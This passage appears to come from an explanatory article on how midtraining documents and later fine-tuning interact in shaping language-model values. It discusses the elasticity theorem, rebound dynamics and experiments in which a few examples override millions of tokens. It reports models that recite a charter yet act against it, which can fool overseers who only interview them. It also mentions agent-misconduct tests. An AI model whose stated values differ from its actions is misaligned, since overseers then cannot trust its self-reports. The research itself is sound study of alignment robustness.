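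The documents were less effective at teaching rules that the fine-tuning examples never showed. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Models learned those five fully with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. Part of this gain came from worked examples inside the documents, because it shrank when the team replaced the examples of those two clauses with general descriptions.

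Fine-tuning could even weaken what the models had learned from the documents. In a second setting, Baines and colleagues midtrained models on the rules of an imaginary "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons and there is a third truth value, "Perhaps". They then fine-tuned the models on solutions that used only half of the rules. The models got better at those rules and worse at the other half.

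The training method also mattered. On a model with 26 billion parameters, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when SFT taught the ambiguous ship assignments, but by only 8 when reinforcement learning without written reasoning taught them. Choosing the cheapest crew always earned the reward in those tasks, and that rule is simpler to find than the charter. In versions that reasoned before answering, the model still knew the charter, and sometimes quoted it word for word before choosing the cheapest crew anyway.

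All of these fine-tuning examples were at least compatible with the documents. Replacing 2% of the ambiguous examples with ones that favoured the other principle largely overrode what the model had learned from 190 million tokens of documents.

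## Which data wins when the stages disagree?

The ship-dispatch result, in which a few fine-tuning examples overrode 190 million tokens of documents, seems to contradict a well-known account of why alignment is fragile. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a model under further training tends to return to the behaviour it learned from its largest dataset, so the effects of a small alignment dataset disappear first. They call this property elasticity, comparing the model to a spring. If dataset size decides the outcome, the documents should have easily outweighed the fine-tuning examples.

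### The elasticity theorem

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. Text that the model finds probable takes fewer bits to store, so a model that fits a dataset well also compresses it well. Their theorem involves a large dataset D₁ (pretraining text, for instance), a small one D₂ (alignment data) and an even smaller amount of new data D₃. Write |D| for the size of a dataset, and let

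k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂. When k is very large and l is very small, the theorem states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

The symbol Θ means "proportional to". As new data arrives, the model's fit to each dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 100 times as large as the alignment data and the constant of proportionality is 1, new data that changes the fit to the pretraining data (γ₁) by 0.001 changes the fit to the alignment data (γ₂) by 0.1. Olmo 3 has at least 2,800 pretraining tokens for each token of preference comparisons, so the same change in γ₁ would come with a change of at least 2.8 in γ₂.

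However, the constant may not be 1. The expressions in the proof give a multiplier of (k + α²) / (α² − 1), where α describes how unevenly probability is spread over possible texts. If k is 100 and α is 2, the alignment data would change about 35 times as fast as the pretraining data.

### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that the model learns all the datasets together, as a single mixture. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Let L₁ and L₂ be the model's average losses on D₁ and D₂. If training on the combined data has reached the lowest possible total loss, the gradients balance:

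|D₁| ∇L₁ + |D₂| ∇L₂ = 0

Any small change in the parameters then satisfies

ΔL₂ = −k · ΔL₁

When k is 100, a change that raises the average loss on the alignment data by 0.1 lowers the loss on the pretraining data by 0.001. This inverse proportion follows directly from the balance between the datasets and involves no unknown constant. However, the two losses move in opposite directions, whereas the theorem has γ₁ and γ₂ moving in the same direction. The proof seems to go wrong by dropping a term as large as the one it keeps. Dataset size therefore determines how sensitive the fit to each dataset is, while the content of the new data determines whether the fit to the alignment data improves or worsens.

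In practice, the stages come one after another, and the balance no longer holds. During SFT, the updates come only from demonstrations, and nothing in the loss preserves the model's fit to web pages. Pretraining text affects the outcome only through the parameters from which SFT starts, unless the developer continues training on some of it, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The theorem has no term for order, so its result is the same whether the alignment data came first, last or mixed in with the rest.

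Ji and colleagues also assume that the datasets are statistically independent and that probability in all of them follows the same heavy-tailed distribution. They describe the choice of distribution as their main theoretical limitation. The independence assumption is doubtful too, because web text already contains many polite answers and refusals.

### Resistance and rebound

*Language Models Resist Alignment* tests two predictions. The first, called resistance, is that a model is easier to move back towards its earlier behaviour than further away from it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models for one pass over a dataset, saved a checkpoint after each third of the data, and collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (backwards) and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forwards). The table compares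 the training losses for the first and last checkpoints of two of the models.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B, backwards | Llama 2 7B, forwards | Llama 3 8B, backwards | Llama 3 8B, forwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.234 | 0.259 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.201 | 0.254 | 0.239 | 0.290 |
| BeaverTails (safe conversation) | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.228 | 0.271 |

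Training backwards gave a lower loss than training forwards in all 27 comparisons across models, datasets and pairs of checkpoints, by 0.1% to 30%. This is consistent with resistance, but it's weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining. Every checkpoint had already had some fine-tuning, so none was the base model. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so if the first checkpoint writes plainer answers than the last, imitating them will produce a lower loss whatever the direction of training.

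The second prediction, rebound, is that a model reverts faster the further alignment has moved it. In one test, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and measured how often the models continued a review in a positive tone. Models trained on more positive reviews scored higher at first, but once the negative training began, their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which the team attributes to resistance as the model nears its pretrained state.

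The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models, across sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also steeper in TinyLlama versions pretrained on more data, over a range of 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

The theorem doesn't explain the film-review result. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs, with a larger dataset as a stiffer spring that stretches less. By that comparison, a model trained on 10,000 positive reviews should change less than one trained on 1,000, but it changed more. They explain this by its greater distance from the pretrained model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this as a stronger restoring force after deeper alignment. The explanation depends on that distance, not on the size of the alignment dataset.

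The same paper suggests that the choice of new examples matters as well as their number. Examples whose answers differ most from the aligned model's own predictions contribute most to the reversion.

### Rebound without pretraining

A model can rebound for reasons unrelated to the amount of pretraining data. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, work out how SFT changes s, the probability that a model gives a desired answer. In a simplified case where every answer is a single token and training on one answer has no side effects on others, s changes in proportion to

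s(1 − s) · [F − s · P₊ + (1 − s) · P₋]

F is positive if the new data resembles the desired answers and negative if it resembles the undesired ones. P₊ measures how concentrated the model's desired answers are. It is the sum of their squared probabilities, given that the answer is a desired one, so it equals 1 if the model always gives the same desired answer and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. P₋ is the same measure for undesired answers.

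Suppose s is 0.9 and the undesired answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If the model has only one desired answer, the last two terms come to −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it has ten equally likely desired answers, they come to −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. The push away from the desired behaviour is therefore about eleven times as strong with one desired answer as with ten. If s is 0.1 and both kinds of answer are equally varied, the push is towards the desired behaviour.

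The formula has no term for pretraining data, and it implies that bad behaviour should be as unstable as good behaviour. Huang and colleagues found this in base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Models fine-tuned on misaligned answers lost most of the misalignment within a few steps of training on ordinary answers. Safety training also wore off faster when the safe answers followed a fixed template than when they varied in style. They present the results as consistent with their formula rather than as direct measurements of its terms.

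Earlier data can also have lasting effects that are not visible in a model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained models on one kind of answer, reversed the training until the models' behaviour had returned to about the base model's level, and then repeated the original training. The longer the original training had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. The elasticity account does not explain why these models still differed from the base model. Huang and colleagues analysed only SFT on limited data and left DPO and RLHF for future work.

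### A few examples against millions of tokens

Baines and colleagues tested what happens when later data favours a different choice from earlier data. The table gives their largest model's results in the dispatch task, on cases where the crew chosen under the charter is not the cheapest. Each cell shows the percentage of charter choices, then the percentage of cheapest choices.

| Fine-tuning examples | After charter documents | After general text only | After profit documents |
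|---|---|---|---|
| All fit both principles | 90 / 7 | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 |
| 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13 / 82 | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 |
| 2% favour the charter | 92 / 5 | 77 / 9 | 38 / 46 |
| All favour the charter | 98 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 92 / 1 |

In the remaining cases, the model chose another crew or gave an answer the researchers could not parse, which happened 38% of the time in one cell. Each cell covers 3,000 decisions but only one training run.

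Replacing 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples cut charter-following from 90% to 13% in the model with charter documents. A model without them followed the charter 37% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning and 5% after the same replacement. The documents therefore still had some effect after the replacement, but they multiplied the odds of choosing the charter's crew over the cheapest by only about 3, compared with about 19 before.

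Baines and colleagues give three different token counts for the 164 examples: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000. They also say that examples range from 300 to 1,200 tokens, which would put the total between about 49,000 and 197,000. The two higher counts fit this range, while 45,000 falls just below it. The exact total is unclear, but even the highest of the three counts is less than a thousandth of the 190 million tokens of documents.

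Only a small part of those tokens directly trained the model, because the SFT loss covers only the answers. Answers make up about 2% of each example, or between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens across all 164 examples, although the model trained on them twice. The documents are also less varied than a total of 190 million tokens would suggest, because that total is about 47.5 million tokens repeated four times.

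Training on more charter documents did not protect the model. After the same 164 examples, the model trained on 1 billion tokens of charter documents followed the charter 17% of the time, compared with 13% for the model trained on 190 million. In the 27-billion-parameter model, 190 million tokens of charter documents gave no protection. It followed the charter 5% of the time, compared with 10% for the version trained on general text.

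### The reverse case

With 2% of charter examples, the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. It still made that choice more often than the one based on the charter, which it made 38% of the time. The full results therefore don't support the paper's claim that the effect is symmetrical and that the charter examples reversed the model's preference.

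The profit documents also made the model considerably more resistant to the charter examples. The same examples took the model trained on general text to 77% charter choices, twice the share for the model trained on profit documents. The profit documents multiplied the odds of choosing the cheapest crew by about 12 before the replacement and about 10 after it, so their effect had hardly weakened. Baines and colleagues identify this as the only case with significant resistance. In the 27-billion-parameter model, charter examples raised charter choices to 78% despite 190 million tokens of profit documents.

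One run can't show why the largest model resisted in this direction but not the other. Choosing the cheapest crew is a simpler rule, and the model already tended to do this without any documents. The profit documents may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency, while the charter documents had to create a new one.

### What the model said and what it did

The change did not show up in conversation. Baines and colleagues compared the model that followed the charter 90% of the time with the one that followed it 13% of the time. They gave both a multiple-choice quiz on the charter's seven clauses, asked how they would choose a crew, and asked whether they would keep to a fairness rule when a cheaper supplier was available. Both models knew the charter about equally well, recited it about equally often and expressed about the same preference for rules over profit.

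After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model continued to follow the charter as the charter's crew became more expensive, but after the 164 examples, it followed the charter much less often as the price rose. The conversational questions also set rules against profit, but as general dilemmas rather than as crew assignments with itemized quotes, which may be one reason they did not reveal this difference.

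The knowledge was still in the model, but it had little influence on the assignments. A developer who only interviewed such a model would conclude that its midtraining had worked. In a separate test on the 27-billion-parameter model, a reminder to follow the charter, which it named, did not noticeably increase charter-following, but a prompt that listed all the rules did.

### When nothing contradicts the documents

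Documents can fail to guide behaviour even when later training doesn't contradict them. The largest model, for example, still broke the two charter clauses missing from its fine-tuning examples almost half the time.

The documents worked partly by showing the charter applied to cases. About half of them followed a case through to a decision, and the rest described the charter only in general terms. For a 12-billion-parameter model, Baines and colleagues replaced all the worked cases with the same number of tokens of description. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% for the usual documents and 22% for general text. Replacing the worked cases eliminated about two-thirds of the gain over general text.

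Reinforcement learning without written reasoning also weakened the influence of the documents, and models trained on different documents all ended up slightly favouring the cheapest crew. But the contrast with SFT may be less sharp than the reported gains of 8 points for reinforcement learning and 34 for SFT suggest. In the full results, which use only prompt layouts absent from fine-tuning, models trained on charter documents followed the charter 40% of the time after SFT, compared with 20% for models trained on general text, a gain of 20 points.

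Reinforcement learning did better in the experiments with the imaginary Python 4 language. SFT had made models worse at the rules it did not demonstrate. In a 31-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering, reinforcement learning increased the use of those rules, but only to about 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70%. This model had rarely used any of the rules at the start, so later training had little to erase.

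### Cases where earlier data lasted

In some other experiments, documents from an earlier training stage kept more of their effect when later data opposed them. Baines and colleagues repeated the work on model spec midtraining by Li, Wichers and colleagues, using Qwen 2.5 32B and tests of misconduct by AI agents. With documents and matching fine-tuning examples, the misconduct rate was 6%. When 2% of the examples opposed the documents, the rate rose to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. At 20% opposing examples, the model with documents reached 67%, the same as the original instruction-tuned model. Qwen 3 32B did not return to its original rate until 80% of the examples opposed the documents.

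The remaining fine-tuning examples may explain some of the difference from the dispatch task, where they fitted either principle. In this replication they supported the midtraining documents, so both midtraining and other fine-tuning data countered the opposing examples.

Documents can also slow the loss of a behaviour when later data is unrelated to it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two Qwen 3 32B checkpoints that Li and colleagues released, one with midtraining before its alignment fine-tuning and one without. Further fine-tuning on general examples eroded the good behaviour of both checkpoints, but the midtrained one lost much less. The result comes from a single run.

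Earlier data can limit how far the effects of harmful examples spread. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests documents of the kind that Young and co-authors used to confine misbehaviour to a special mode. When a model was later fine-tuned on risky advice, having trained on these documents lowered its misalignment rate from 49% to 21% on questions about the same kind of advice, and from 41% to 17% on other subjects. The documents gave the model a way to interpret the later examples, as behaviour that belongs only in the special mode, rather than simply opposing them.

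### Do the two accounts conflict?

Elasticity and the dispatch result describe different training setups, so they conflict only if both are claims about which dataset wins in general. The theorem describes a model that has learned from all the data together, where a larger dataset has more influence because it supplies more of the total loss. Baines and colleagues trained their model on the charter documents before the 164 examples. During training on the examples, the documents no longer contributed to any update and affected the outcome only through the parameters that the earlier training had set.

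The charter documents were also a tiny dataset compared with the trillions of tokens normally used in pretraining, though a large one compared with the 164 examples. A supporter of elasticity could therefore treat the charter as the alignment data and expect the model to lose it first. But if the model had only returned to its earlier behaviour, charter-following would have fallen to around 37%, the rate without charter documents. It fell to 13%, so the new examples must have taught a preference of their own.

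How directly the data addresses the tested choice explains the result better than the amount of data does. All 164 fine-tuning examples that distinguished between the two principles favoured the cheapest crew, while the other 8,028 fitted both. Because SFT trains a model to match its data, it trained this one to choose the cheapest crew when the principles conflicted. The charter documents addressed the same choice, but as memos and reports rather than as answers to a dispatcher's request.

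The two studies also measure different things. The theorem concerns fit averaged over a whole dataset, while the dispatch test records one decision. The charter documents averaged about 1,000 tokens. If a single token in such a document names the chosen crew, and the model's probability for that token falls from 0.9 to 0.13, the loss on the token rises by ln(0.9 / 0.13) = 1.93, but the average loss over the document rises by only about 0.002. A model could therefore reverse nearly all its decisions while fitting the documents almost as well as before, which would also explain how it could still recite the charter.

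Neither study completely separates these explanations. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to train a model on the same documents and examples in the opposite order, or mix them, and then measure both how well the model fits the text and what decisions it makes.

### Would comparisons have the same effect?

The dispatch result does not show how easily preference comparisons could override midtraining, because the 164 examples were demonstrations and the pipeline had no preference training at any stage. Ji and colleagues did use preference training in a follow-up to their film-review test, using DPO instead of SFT for the reversal. The models still rebounded, and Ji and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm does not affect elasticity. That conclusion is broad for a test of writing style that reversed training on demonstrations.

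If every comparison set the charter's crew against the cheapest one and preferred the cheapest, DPO would push the model in the same direction as the demonstrations. When the labels are unanimous, the ideal DPO solution is to prefer the cheapest crew with certainty, so in principle a small number of comparisons could be enough. In practice, training usually stops well short of that solution, and most comparisons in an ordinary dataset would not contrast the two principles.

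SFT and DPO should differ more when the data contains both views. Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a mixture in which 80% of the examples fitted both principles, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured the cheapest crew. This removed most of the effect of midtraining, as expected, because SFT moves a model towards the balance in its data. Under the DPO formula used earlier for partisan opinions, evenly divided comparisons leave the reference model's odds unchanged, so the model trained on charter documents would still favour the charter by about 13 to 1. Nobody has tested this prediction on a model with midtrained values.
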